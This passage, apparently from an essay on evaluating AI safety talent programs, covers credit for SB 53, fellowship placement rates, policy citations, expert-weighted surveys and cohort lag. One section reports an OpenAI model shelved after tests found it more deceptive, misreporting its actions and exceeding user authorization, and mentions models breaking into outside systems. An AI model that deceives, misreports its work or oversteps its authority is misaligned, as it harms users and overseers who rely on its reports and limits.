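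It is also unclear which changes to count as successes. In September, legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. Sunny Gandhi, a vice president of Encode, defended the narrower whistleblower protections as a balance between the public's interests and companies' trade secrets, while Oakland Privacy, an early supporter of the bill, was disappointed by them. Newsom might not have signed the bill without these concessions. An evaluator who credits the sponsors with the law should also ask whether they proposed, accepted or resisted each one.

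Many groups can claim a success like this. They include the sponsors and Anthropic, which provided what Wiener's spokesman called "technical assistance". Encode told reporters for CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* that the governor's office had helped shape the final amendments. Project Liberty's newsletter *From veto to victory* (2025) credits several groups. To limit double counting, an evaluator can ask each group what share of the credit it deserves. If five groups answer 50%, 50%, 40%, 30% and 30%, the shares add up to 200%, and the evaluator can halve them. This method rewards boasting, so it helps to ask each group about the others too.

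### Counting placements instead

Tracing SB 53 properly would take weeks of interviews. Counting alumni who work in government is much quicker, and policy fellowships mostly publish figures of this kind. In a 2026 job advertisement, the Horizon Institute for Public Service reports a 100% placement rate, with more than 80 fellows placed full-time since 2022 and 35 more to come that year.

Placing fellows is what the program does, so that rate isn't an outcome in the usual sense. What fellows do afterwards is more informative, though that figure also depends on the definition. Horizon Institute for Public Service's 2025 call for applicants, *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, gives a figure of 100% for alumni but counts graduate programs. A newer version, reposted in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), gives over 90% for those who moved into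 full-time policy and government roles. The lower figure is probably better to quote because it is closer to what a funder wants to know, but it still isn't comparable with GovAI's 60%, which covers only AI governance.

Neither percentage accounts for what would have happened without the program. Founders Pledge, a charitable funder, reports in its assessment *Horizon Institute for Public Service* that fellows said the program affected their decision to enter public service. This is relevant evidence about careers, but people often speak well of a program that paid them and found them a job.

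The larger problem is showing that someone placed in a post affected policy. Senator Jim Banks, whose office hosted a Horizon fellow, introduced the GAIN AI Act in August 2025, a bill to give American customers priority in buying advanced chips. Reporters asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill and got no reply, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. The fellow's role, if any, is unknown, so the link is "not shown". The bill is also a poor example of policy change because Congress left it out of that year's final defense act.

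A Stanford fellowship provides a clearer record of a fellow's role. In Stanford HAI's *Tech Ethics & Policy*, a student named Jia describes working with a Senate committee team to finalize S.4495, a bill on how federal agencies buy and use AI. She says her job was to help everyone "navigate this bill and push it out of committee." A fellow from the previous year had helped organize a hearing that led to the bill. So the program can document that two fellows contributed, which is more than anyone can document for the Banks fellow. It can't show that the bill would have been different without them, and S.4495 never became law.

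### Counting citations in policy documents

Overton is a database of policy documents from governments, international bodies and think tanks. Its software finds references to research in these documents, so an evaluator can look up which ones cite a fellow's papers. The search takes minutes and can find citations the fellow didn't know about.

In *Overton: A bibliometric database of policy document citations* (2022), Martin Szomszor and Euan Adie found that the database has enough links to research to support citation analysis in some subjects, such as health, economics, social care and the environment. AI was not among their examples. Adie founded Overton, so he had an interest in the result, though the finding is too limited to be very promotional.

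Zhichao Fang and colleagues, in *Science cited in policy documents* (2024), searched Overton for more than 18 million papers published between 2010 and 2019 and found that policy documents had cited only 3.9% of them. If policy documents cited a program's 50 papers at that rate, an evaluator would expect to find about two cited papers, with roughly a one in seven chance of finding none. A program with four cited papers therefore might not be doing better than a program with one.

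The count can also be too low or too high. Lawmakers seldom put reference lists in bills, and officials may use a memo without citing it or keep their own documents private. Overton also includes think tanks, where many policy fellows work. If one fellow at a think tank cites another fellow's paper, this counts as a policy citation even if no official has read either document. A coder should separate government documents from the rest and then read the passage around each citation. A footnote listing ten papers doesn't show which one changed an official's mind.

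For SB 53, the most useful place to search would be the June 2025 report by the governor's experts. If the report cited an alum's paper in support of publishing safety frameworks, that would be a reason to interview the experts about the paper. Overton is good for finding such cases to trace, but much less useful for ranking programs.

### Who stopped GPT-6.1 Astra?

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The company had planned to launch the model in October. In tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, didn't always report its actions accurately and tended to go beyond what users had authorized. Jain said it had done worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*.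 *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* calls the decision a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds.

The press coverage doesn't support crediting anyone with stopping the release. Jain explained the decision to reporters, but a head of safety systems would do that whether they had fought for it, merely agreed with it or had only just learned of it. Rai and The Free Press Journal give Jain's reasons without reporting who made the decision, and neither connects it to a talent program. If a talent program could show that one of its alumni stopped the release, this would be one of the most impressive results any program has claimed.

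The circumstances suggest several rival explanations. The test results may have been so poor that any competent management would have stopped the launch. OpenAI was also under unusual pressure. Since July, its models had broken into the developer platform Hugging Face and accessed an Australian health database, and Altman had just backed calls for a slower pace of development. Executives might therefore have shelved a model they would have released a year earlier. The company may also have had commercial reasons it didn't mention.

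An evaluator who wanted to credit an individual would need answers to these questions, preferably from documents written at the time:

- Who had the power to approve or stop the release, and who advised them?
- Did anyone recommend shelving the model before senior executives favored it?
- Did someone set the standard that Astra failed before the results came in, and did anyone argue for lowering it?
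- Who designed the two evaluations, and would OpenAI have noticed the problem without them?
- Had the company released an earlier model with similar results?

A coder could justify "probable" or higher with a dated message in which an employee recommended a halt, followed by minutes showing that an executive changed position because of it. The answer to the third or fourth question could be someone quite junior, or someone who left the company long ago. A person who wrote a good test of deception in 2024 may have done more to stop Astra than anyone at the final meeting, and a coder who recorded only senior posts would miss that person.

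The evaluator would then have to establish what the program contributed to the person's career, as with Woodside. Even an internal OpenAI document proving its author's influence would not show whether a fellowship gave that person the skills, the job or the willingness to object.

### Secrecy and prevented harms

OpenAI is unlikely to show such documents to an outside evaluator. Interviews can partly replace them, but the people who know most may be unable to talk freely. William Saunders, a former member of the Superalignment team, told a Senate committee in 2024 that departing staff stood to lose their equity in OpenAI unless they agreed not to criticize the company. OpenAI had by then said it would release former staff from these terms, but current staff and people who hope to work at another lab have other reasons to be careful. Current staff may also exaggerate the influence of colleagues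 they like.

An evaluator can promise anonymity and ask two or three people before any of them sees the others' answers. The evaluator can also let a trusted outsider read the evidence in confidence and publish only a grade. This would protect the sources, but donors would have to trust someone else's judgment, as they did with 80,000 Hours' private case files.

Valuing a prevented harm is even harder, because the incidents that Astra would have caused never happened. A rough estimate could start from the company's own tests. Suppose that Astra would have seriously exceeded its authority once in 100,000 tasks, and that its predecessor does so once in 200,000. At ten million tasks a day, Astra would have caused 100 serious incidents a day. The older model, which people keep using instead, causes 50, so the decision not to release Astra prevents 50 a day. If OpenAI fixed the problem and released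 the model three months later, the benefit would last only those three months. Outsiders don't know any of these numbers, so an evaluator should report "helped stop a release" as influence and give a wide range for the impact.

The same invisibility may distort comparisons between programs. The launch of a new safety team is announced, but there is no announcement when an alum talks a manager out of a bad idea, and the alum may not know that the idea would have gone ahead. Programs that train people for public roles will therefore look better than programs that train people to work inside companies, regardless of which do more good.

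### The case for counting posts anyway

People who prefer to count posts can reply that posts can at least be checked. Anyone can confirm that Glaese took charge of OpenAI's safety teams in July 2026. An evaluator who tries to find out who stopped Astra will mostly collect stories from people with something to gain, and nobody outside OpenAI can confirm the answer. Program staff also choose which stories to offer, so a report built on traced decisions may be less reliable than a list of jobs. Someone in a senior post may also affect decisions for years to come, which a search for past effects would miss.

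This is a stronger reason to publish the list than to rely on it alone. Leike's titles were also public and checkable, but they would have misled anyone who wanted to know how much computing power he controlled.

A sensible compromise is to code the posts of every alum and trace decisions for a few alumni chosen at random, alongside the cases that program staff are proudest of. Suppose 60 alumni hold posts at labs or in government, and the evaluator picks 12 at random and asks each for the most important decision they affected. If three of the 12 claims reach "probable", the best estimate is that 15 of the 60 alumni have a claim that would do so, although the true number could easily be from about 5 to 33. This estimate is imprecise, but unlike the proudest cases, the random sample provides a stated error and includes people who changed nothing.

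## Asking experts and peers who matters and what helped them

People who work alongside an alum often know what that person changed, even when no document records it. Asking them is much quicker than tracing a decision, and they may know about work inside labs and government offices that citation databases miss. But surveys of experts and peers often merge three questions that need separate answers:

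- Whose work has changed what other people in the field do?
- How much good will this person's career probably do?
- Which programs helped this person, and how much?

Experts asked who is promising might name a first-year PhD student who has influenced nobody so far and owes most of that promise to an undergraduate supervisor. If asked who has been influential, they might instead name someone who founded a research agenda in 2015, influenced hundreds of people, has since retired and never attended a program. To judge a program, an evaluator also needs to know what helped each person.

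### The 2020 survey

Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving, ran the best-documented survey of this kind. Between September and November 2020, it surveyed people doing or considering "longtermist" work (work that aims to make the long-run future go better) about which organizations, writings and groups had helped them.

Open Philanthropy's staff first asked well-connected advisers in several fields, including technical AI safety and biosecurity, to nominate people whose careers had come to look much more valuable since mid-2017. A nominee should be promising enough that the adviser would give up a one-time $150,000 donation to their second-favorite organization to keep the person from being magically barred from the field for good. Staff expected advisers to interpret this standard in different ways.

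Of the 242 people invited, 217 (about 90%) replied. That is a remarkably high rate for a survey that probably took most people three hours, though each respondent got $200 for themselves or a charity. The high rate limits nonresponse bias, since the 25 people who did not reply could hardly have changed the main results, but it does not correct for the omission of people whom no adviser nominated.

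Eli Rose ran the *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (Rose, 2021) with Claire Zabel, who led this area of Open Philanthropy's grantmaking. Rose sorted the respondents by the work they seemed likely to do. Some were heading for AI research or AI policy, but others worked on community-building or broader research, and many were too early in their careers to classify. The results therefore describe a wider group than people in AI safety.

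The survey also covers only the second and third questions. Advisers chose people for the expected value of their careers, and respondents reported what had helped them, but nobody asked whose work had already changed the field.

### How assessors set the expert weights

Rose and Zabel thought that helping someone with a very valuable career did more good than helping someone with a less valuable one. They therefore had each respondent assigned an expert weight, a number representing the expected value of that person's career. Two people with weights of 50 counted as much as one person with a weight of 100.

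Staff took career details and plans from the survey answers and collected comments from advisers who knew the respondents. One adviser then gave each of the 217 people a weight, usually relying on general impressions. Other advisers entered weights only where they disagreed, and anyone could change a weight after discussion. Staff then normalized the weights and averaged them for each person.

This saved the advisers a lot of time, but it makes their agreement hard to interpret. An adviser who would have chosen 60 on their own may see a 40 and leave it unchanged. For a little-known respondent, the final weight may be one person's guess that nobody else felt able to challenge.

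Most respondents had weights below 100, while a few had much larger ones. In a hypothetical survey where 207 people have a weight of 50 and ten have a weight of 1,000, the ten would hold 49% of the total weight. The effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, would be about 39, so the weighted results would be roughly as noisy as an unweighted survey of 39 people.

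Open Philanthropy's staff tested the weighted results by leaving out everyone with a weight of 25 or less, about 30% of respondents. The main results barely changed. This is only mildly reassuring, because people with low weights have little effect on a weighted total. Leaving out the ten people with the highest weights would be a harder test. Outsiders can't run it because the staff kept the weights private, which was probably the only decent way to treat respondents.

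### Four measures of what helped

Open Philanthropy's staff computed four main metrics from the answers. Two used open questions, and two used a list of 34 "influences" (organizations, pieces of writing and places for discussion).

| Metric | What respondents did | Calculation | List shown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top factors | Named the four things that had most increased their expected positive impact | An item's listings divided by all 867 listings | No |
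| Mentions | Described what had helped them, in their own words | Share of respondents who mentioned the item at all | No |
| Impact points | Rated how much each of the 34 influences had helped or hindered them | An item's net points divided by all net points | Yes |
| Top influences | Chose the three influences that had helped them most | An item's listings divided by all listings | Yes |

For impact points, "slightly helped" scored +1, "helped" scored +3 and "helped a lot" scored +10. The matching answers for hindrance scored −1, −3 and −10. Respondents could use each of the two extreme answers at most three times. If someone gave two answers for one influence, staff averaged them, so "slightly hindered" and "helped" came to (−1 + 3) / 2, or 1 point. For the weighted version of each metric, staff multiplied each person's contribution by their expert weight before adding the contributions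 up.

The choice of +1, +3 and +10 can change which program ranks higher. A fellowship that helped four people a lot gets 40 points, and a course that slightly helped 30 people gets 30. If the scores were 1, 2 and 4 instead, the fellowship would get 16 points and the course would still get 30. The steeper scale is easier to defend if a few large effects matter most, but nobody derived it from data.

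Staff also needed a rule for dividing credit in the two metrics that counted listings. MIRI and CFAR had run AIRCS and the summer fellows program jointly, so each got half the credit. Anna Salamon, a co-founder of CFAR, recommended that ratio. If ten people listed AIRCS, MIRI and CFAR would each get five listings, and AIRCS would get none under its own name. This suits a funder deciding how much to give each organization. An evaluator of AIRCS would want to keep the ten listings together, so they should record the program and the organization separately from the start. Staff also split credit for 80,000 Hours' coaching between the organization and the coach.

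In response to the open questions, people named many influences that no program could take credit for. Only about 38% of the 867 top factors were specific people or items from the list of 34. The rest included supportive families, medical school and a generally altruistic outlook. Top factors therefore give some idea of how much a program mattered compared with the rest of someone's life, while impact points mostly compare programs with one another.

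### How the rankings moved

Showing people a list changed the results a good deal. These are the ranks on the weighted versions of the metrics for local groups, and the ranks that Open Philanthropy reports for itself:

| Item | Open questions | With the list |
|---|---|---|
| Local groups, including student groups | First, or tied for first with 80,000 Hours | Fourth or seventh |
| Open Philanthropy | 13th or 15th | First or second |

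Rose suspects that when asked a question such as "did this organization help you?", some people instead answer whether they like the organization. This would favor Open Philanthropy, which had paid respondents for the survey and could see their names. Some people may also have credited it for funding other items on the list. Staff advised readers to mostly ignore its high rank and left it out of their final list of top influences.

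A list can also help people remember, so the open answers are not necessarily more accurate. Someone may have been introduced to an important contact at a workshop five years ago and remember the workshop only when they see its name. Even the open questions involved some prompting, since everyone knew who was asking and why. Rose had no clear explanation for why some items did better with the list and others did better without it.

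Some respondents also contradicted themselves. Rose examined 50 of them closely and found that about 20% had named one influence among their top factors, but later replaced it with another they had not named the first time. If those 50 were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 33%. These respondents were careful and answered in detail, so a quick alumni survey is unlikely to get more consistent answers.

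OpenAI moved for another reason. Its scores were much higher with expert weights than without them, because its employees tended to have high weights and to credit their employer. If ten employees, each with a weight of 300, gave OpenAI 10 points apiece, its unweighted score would be 100 and its weighted score 30,000. A book that got 10 points from each of 30 people with weights of 60 would have a higher unweighted score, 300, but a lower weighted score, 18,000.

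A job at OpenAI also helps people in a different way from a course or fellowship. Employees may have meant that the job let them do useful work, and some may have been crediting one colleague or small team. The survey took place before several OpenAI employees left to found Anthropic. An evaluator should put current employers in a separate category, because otherwise a lab can get most of the credit for someone a program placed there.

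Some ranks were unreliable because they were based on few responses. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), CFAR and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), an Oxford research center, came third, fourth and fifth on unweighted top factors, but fewer than 16 of the 217 respondents listed each one. Rose reported no significance tests. One commenter replied that the survey had more statistical power than its 217 respondents suggest, because each person had rated many items. That would help when comparing items rated by the same people, but it would not make the sample more representative.

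The four metrics agreed more about the best-known names. Rose put 80,000 Hours, CEA, local groups, FHI and the writings of Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Peter Singer in a group that did well on all four. OpenAI, CFAR and LessWrong did well on some metrics and worse on others. The top-ranked item in the first group depends on the question asked.

The highest-scoring influences in the survey got about 40 times as many impact points as the lowest-scoring, and none got more than 10% of the total. Rose and Zabel had thought beforehand that a few efforts might have had more than 100 times the impact of the rest. The results are some evidence against such extreme concentration, but the scale limited what respondents could report. Someone who owed their whole career to one workshop could give it only ten times as many points as a podcast that had helped slightly. The comparison also doesn't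 account for what each effort cost.

### What the 2023 survey can and cannot rank

The same team ran a similar survey in 2023, with 329 respondents. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* gives the share who named each item among their top four influences without a list:

| Item | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| EA Global and EAGx conferences | 38 | 12% |
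| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| Redwood Research's bootcamps (MLAB or REMIX) | 7 | 2% |
| SERI MATS, as MATS was then called | 6 | 2% |
| AGI Safety Fundamentals, online | 5 | 2% |

The figures measure total reach among the people surveyed, which depends on a program's size and age as well as its quality. The survey mainly captured effects from 2020 to 2022, when MATS was just starting and had few alumni. Many university groups had been running for years, and far more people had passed through them. The gap in the figures therefore doesn't show that university groups are about 14 times as effective as MATS.

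A fairer comparison would divide each program's count by the number of respondents who had attended it. In the 2020 survey, 155 of 217 people had had contact with a local group. If contact with university groups was equally common in 2023, about 235 of the 329 respondents had had it, and 35% of those named university groups. Nobody has published how many respondents had done MATS. If 15 had, 40% of them named it, slightly more than for university groups, but if 60 had, only 10% did. Even this comparison would miss alumni who had quit the field, because the survey did not reach them.

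Six people are too few to support much of a ranking. Sampling error alone puts the plausible range for MATS at about 3 to 13 people out of 329, so the survey cannot separate MATS from Redwood's bootcamps or the online course. A more serious problem is that staff found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through organizations that run such programs, and an organization that suggests its own contacts is likely to get more mentions. Asya says her team tries to correct for some of these effects when it uses the data, but the published percentages are uncorrected.

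The most widely useful figure is that 60% of respondents named at least one program or organization that her team was funding. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide to careers in running such programs, cites it as "over 60%" to support the claim that this work helped the field grow. It is some evidence for that, since respondents weren't given a list and could have named anything. But 80,000 Hours came second in the same survey, and both it and the funder benefit from a high number.

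Other surveys have produced different lists because they asked different people or different questions. In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, which anyone in effective altruism could take, the most common answers were personal contact, 80,000 Hours' website, the charity evaluator GiveWell and local groups. GiveWell is in neither of Rose's top groups, probably because far fewer of Open Philanthropy's respondents cared mainly about global poverty.

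80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025) reports what 38 leaders of AI safety organizations recommended to people building the skills to get hired. BlueDot's courses came first, followed by the Talos Fellowship, MATS and GovAI's fellowships. These recommendations are useful to applicants, but a leader may recommend BlueDot because it has room for thousands of people or because it is well known.

### Who judges whom

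Some of Open Philanthropy's nominating advisers worked at organizations in the survey. Some of the assessors who set the expert weights had a different conflict of interest, because they sat on a committee that also decided how much money some of those organizations received. According to Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support*, members voted on how to divide a budget among the funder's largest grantees in the effective altruism community, and staff averaged the votes. The committee's judgments set the size of Open Philanthropy's $7.7 million grant to MIRI and of two grants to CEA worth $7.5 million.

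A committee member who had backed MIRI's work would tend to value the work of MIRI's employees. Giving those employees high weights would then raise the score of whatever had helped them, which might include MIRI's workshops. Nothing published shows that this happened, and people who had studied the organizations closely were also the best informed about them. Still, the weights are not an independent check on the grants. Staff took one sensible precaution by giving the same weight to all six respondents who worked at Open Philanthropy or were close to it.

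Fame is harder to correct for. People who had been in the field longer tended to get higher weights because they had had time to do impressive things, while assessors assumed that newcomers would turn out closer to average. This is a reasonable way to forecast one person's career, but it penalizes a new program because its best alumni still look average. Rose also estimated that people often took two to four years to become known to the advisers after first hearing about these ideas.

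Advisers also cannot nominate people they have never met. If two programs each have 20 excellent alumni, and advisers know 16 from one and 8 from the other, the first will look twice as successful. This gives a program in Berkeley, where many of the advisers' friends work, an advantage over an online one. Among the people invited, those at the edge of Open Philanthropy's social network also seemed somewhat less likely to reply.

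Respondents may also misremember their past. The 2020 survey asked for the best age to have first heard about effective altruism, and the average answer was 16, four years younger than the average age at which respondents actually heard about it. Rose warns that people may want to seem to have always been sympathetic, or may remember their younger selves as more like their present ones. Similar errors could affect what people say about a workshop that they now see as part of their life story.

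With local groups, it can be unclear who helped whom. Rose found that a fair number of respondents had founded or organized the groups they credited. Running a group may well have deepened their commitment, but ordinary members might have gained much less.

Programs' own surveys have many of the same faults. MATS surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 responses. The analysts warn that engaged and successful alumni were much more likely to respond, and they treat what alumni say about MATS's effect as opinion, not as a controlled estimate. The 2020 survey had a similar problem. Almost everyone in it was a success story, and someone whom a workshop had put off AI safety for good would not have been invited.

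### The case for weights and equal votes

Rose recommends the weighted metrics to anyone who cares about effects on the world and trusts the assessors' judgments. Giving everyone the same weight is also a judgment about their careers, and almost certainly a worse one. Rose still used the unweighted metrics as a check, and found that things that helped many people had usually helped those with high weights too.

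The weights, like 80,000 Hours' impact adjustments, reflect the assessors' views about which problems matter and which employers do good, so they suit a funder's private decisions better than a public comparison. One commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* argued that if recruiting people to work on catastrophic risks counts as having led to DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, it has probably done much more harm than good so far. Asya replied that this recruiting would then also deserve credit for the wider movement concerned about these risks, without which she thinks the world would be worse off. The evaluator should report each metric with and without the weights and say which groups of people account for the difference.

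Rose also recommends giving each of the four metrics an equal vote, because all four have faults and there is no obvious way to decide which faults are worse. This prevents an evaluator from picking the metric that favors a preferred program. But the four metrics are not independent. Two rely on the list and two do not, so giving each an equal vote is also a choice to weight prompted and unprompted answers equally.

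Averaging ranks can also hide the variation that matters most to an evaluator. Open Philanthropy's four ranks average about eighth, although none of them is close to eighth. Local groups average about third. Evaluators should report the range, and find out why an item's rank changed before giving it a single one.

### A better design for nominations

A few fairly easy changes can improve the question about what helped people. Someone other than the funder should run the survey and ask the open question before showing any list of programs. The list should be in random order and include a program that does not exist. If 4% of respondents say the invented program helped them, a figure of 6% for a real program is only weak evidence that it helped anyone. Each program's percentage should then be calculated out of the number of people who attended it, taken from attendance records.

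To find influential people, evaluators need a separate panel and a narrower question than "Who matters in AI safety?", which encourages people to name whoever is famous. It is better to ask each panelist to name up to five people outside their own organization whose work changed what the panelist did in the past three years, and to describe the change. The description gives evaluators something to check and helps them distinguish people who have had influence from people who are only promising.

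Two or three panels are better than one, perhaps drawn from labs, nonprofit research groups and government. Members should write down their nominations before talking to one another, and none should fund or work for a program under review. In a field this small, excluding funders and staff will rule out some of the best-informed people. They can still give evidence to a panel, or their votes can be reported separately so that readers can disregard them.

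Comparing independent panels also gives a rough estimate of how many people they all missed. If two panels name 30 people each and 12 names appear on both lists, the panels have found 48 people in total. Ecologists estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping by multiplying the two catches and dividing by the overlap. Here that gives 30 × 30 / 12, or 75 people, so about 27 are missing from both lists. The true number is probably higher, because both panels will tend to name the same famous people, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate.

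A second group of experts can then rate the nominees without knowing which programs they attended. For each person, the evaluator prepares a short file with up to five pieces of work and evidence of what other people did with them, leaving out names, employers and programs. The files should also cover rejected applicants, so that the raters can compare them with alumni. Raters will still recognize some of the work, and they should say when they do so that the evaluator can check whether those ratings are higher. Blind rating works poorly for people whose main achievements are secret, so the evaluator still needs confidential testimony from their colleagues.

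Each file needs several ratings, and the evaluator should publish how well the raters agreed before discussing the files. Reviewers of machine-learning papers agree only moderately, and careers are probably harder to judge than papers. If any two raters' scores correlate at r, the average of k raters' scores has a reliability of kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), which is its expected correlation with the average from another panel of the same size. If r is 0.3, three raters give a reliability of 0.56, and ten are needed to exceed 0.8. Ten raters spending 15 minutes on each of 200 files would need 500 hours in total. Three raters would probably be enough to compare the averages of two large cohorts, but not to decide which of two alumni deserves the higher expert weight.

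## Allowing for the years between a program and its results

Even ten careful raters would give low scores to people who left a program six months ago, because their files would be almost empty. Some of those people will become influential years from now, and others never will. The time between taking part in a program and having measurable influence is called the lag. Statisticians call a record censored when the result has not yet appeared but still may. If an evaluator counts censored records as failures, older programs will look better than newer ones mostly because their participants have had more time.

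### Comparing cohorts at the same age

The simplest remedy is to compare cohorts at the same number of months after the program. Suppose a 2022 cohort now has 40 citations per person and a 2024 cohort has 12. If the 2022 cohort had 8 per person at the same point after its program, the 2024 cohort is ahead.

Comparing cohorts at the same number of years after their programs requires dated records. Most citation databases list citations by year, so an evaluator can work out how many the older cohort had in 2024. Evaluators can't find out later whom experts would have nominated in 2024, so program staff need to save dated survey answers and job lists from the start. This comparison also doesn't correct for changes in the field. A 2024 paper has more potential citers in its first two years than a 2022 paper had, which is another reason to divide citations by the average for the field and year.

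MATS bases its 80% employment figure only on alumni who graduated before 2025, which is a cruder version of the same idea. This excludes people who have barely had time to look for a job, but it still mixes alumni just over a year out of the program with others four years out.

### Estimating the time to a first result

If the newest cohort is one year old, an equal-age comparison leaves out everything the older cohorts did after their first year. A survival curve includes those later years. Medical researchers use survival curves to estimate how long patients live when many are still alive at the end of a study. An evaluator can use one to estimate how long alumni go without a first result.

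Suppose an evaluator follows ten alumni from several cohorts and checks once a year whether an outside group has built on their work:

| Year after the program | People followed with no earlier result | First results that year | Estimated share still without a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 = 90% |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 90% × 4/6 = 60% |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 60% × 2/3 = 40% |

After the first year, three people drop out of the calculation because they finished the program only a year ago. One more drops out after the second year for the same reason. Each still counts for the years the evaluator could observe.

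Only four of the ten people have had a result so far, but the curve gives an estimate of 60% within three years. Deleting the four people with short records would give four out of six, or 67%. That is too high if any of the successes came from a recent cohort, because the evaluator would be keeping the fast members of that cohort and deleting the slow ones. With ten people, the plausible range for the 60% estimate is about 26% to 93%.

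The method assumes that recent alumni will do as well as earlier alumni did the same number of years after the program, which may be wrong if the program has changed whom it admits. It also assumes that people who stop answering surveys resemble those who keep answering. Someone known to have left the field for good should stay in the calculation as a person without a result, because treating them as censored would mean assuming that they will succeed as often as people who are still trying.

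A curve can also show whether a program only helps people get results sooner. In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, 10% said the program had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. Suppose 60% of alumni and 60% of similar people outside the program eventually get a result, but the alumni get theirs six months sooner. An evaluator may find a large gap between the two groups after one year but will find none after ten.

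### Five MATS cohorts

The unsigned selection analysis by MATS (2026), dated May 10, tracks publications for five cohorts and shows a very large effect of cohort age. Its prose sometimes contradicts its tables and figures. According to the text, for example, application data explain at most about 25% of the variation in mentors' ratings, but the estimates next to that claim are 8%, 34% and 26% for three cohorts. It is therefore safer to use only the tables, and only as an illustration. The totals in MATS's calls for applications combine all the cohorts, so they cannot replace the tables here.

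Mean citations per tracked fellow were 41.7 for cohort 5.0, 33.0 for 6.0, 10.3 for 7.0, 0.9 for 8.0 and 2.2 for 9.0. The 9.0 fellows had had only about six months to publish, compared with about two years for the 6.0 fellows, so the 95% drop from cohort 5.0 to 9.0 is misleading unless one accounts for how long each cohort had had to publish.

Cohort 8.0 is older than 9.0 and yet has fewer citations, probably because the rule of counting fellows only in their latest round moved 75 people to the extension of cohort 8 and left just 21 under 8.0. Cohort 9 has no separate extension in the data. Putting each extension back with its main program gives a smoother picture:

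| Cohort, with any extension | Fellows tracked | Share who had published | Mean citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 51 | 65% | 43.8 |
| 6 | 75 | 76% | 35.1 |
| 7 | 73 | 77% | 15.7 |
| 8 | 96 | 59% | 6.7 |
| 9 | 87 | 14% | 2.2 |

Cohorts 6 and 7 have about the same share of fellows who have published, but cohort 7 has less than half as many citations per fellow. Most fellows who publish seem to do so within two years, while their citations keep growing for much longer. An evaluator could therefore compare cohorts 5, 6 and 7 on publication now, but should wait before comparing them on citations.

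Dividing citations by time does not make older and newer cohorts comparable, because very few citations arrive in the first half-year. A paper takes months to write, and other people take months more to cite it. The 6.0 fellows collected about 1.4 citations a month and the 9.0 fellows about 0.4, but a fair comparison needs the number of citations the 6.0 fellows had after six months, which an evaluator could reconstruct from dated citation records.

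### Early signals

Evaluators would not have to wait if something they could measure during a program predicted what people did years later. MATS fellows write a research plan, which reviewers grade. In MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?*, the analysts correlated these grades with mentors' ratings and with later publications:

| Cohort | Mentor ratings | Whether the fellow published | Number of publications |
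|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | +0.23 | +0.08 | +0.03 |
| 8.0 | +0.11 | −0.03 | −0.04 |
| 9.0 | +0.06 | +0.04 | +0.04 |

The correlations with publication are all close to zero, and both of the 8.0 figures are negative, though the text describes them as "generally positive". The text also overstates the importance of the decline from +0.23 to +0.06. The first figure comes from 72 fellows and the last from 86, so the plausible ranges are roughly 0 to 0.44 and −0.15 to 0.27. Chance could easily account for the difference, and reviewers also used different grading schemes.

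The grades may still be useful. Only 12 of the 87 fellows in cohort 9.0 had published (13 in another table), so the last row mostly tests whether good plans lead to very quick publication. A careful plan for a difficult project might even delay publication.

The analysts could also study only people whom MATS had admitted, who were already fairly similar. Suppose that if every applicant wrote a research plan and took part, the quality of their plans would correlate at 0.5 with their later success. If quality varies only half as much among fellows as among applicants, the correlation among fellows drops to about 0.28. The same problem affects a coding test that MATS used in selection. Test scores predicted admission fairly well in three cohorts but barely correlated with mentors' ratings afterwards. The test may be useless, or the people admitted with low scores may have had other strengths.

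Mentors' ratings are probably a better early signal, since mentors watch fellows work for months, but they contain less information than they appear to. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* reports that mentors score fellows on technical skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission, and that a single factor accounts for 60% to 69% of the variation in the scores. A mentor who is impressed by a fellow tends to give high marks for everything. The average rating also stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 for four cohorts. The cohorts may have been equally good, or mentors may grade fellows against one another, in which case the ratings can't be used to compare cohorts.

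Even if grades on fellows' research plans correlate strongly with later influence, a program that raises the grades might not raise the influence. In the 1980s, doctors gave some heart attack patients drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, which predicted death. A large trial then found that two of the drugs suppressed the heartbeats, but that patients taking them died more often than patients taking a placebo. Similarly, program staff could coach fellows to write better research plans without changing what the fellows did afterwards. Before relying on plan grades, an evaluator would want to know whether the programs that raised them most also had the most influence years later. AI safety probably has too few old cohorts to test this yet.

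Peer nomination also involves a delay, which Rose used Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey to estimate at two to four years. That estimate counts from when people first hear about effective altruism rather than from when they attend a program, so an evaluator cannot simply add it to a graduation date.

Rose's estimate of the typical delay may also be too short because the survey focused on people who had become more promising since mid-2017. The average respondent had first heard about the ideas in 2015. For people who first heard about them that year, the survey could pick up only delays of roughly two to five years, so it would have missed anyone who needed eight.

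### The "Yellow Berets"

Talented people will usually have better careers ten years later whether or not a program helped them, so waiting does not solve the problem of selection. One remedy is a comparison group of applicants who nearly got in. Medical researchers have followed some groups of this kind for decades.

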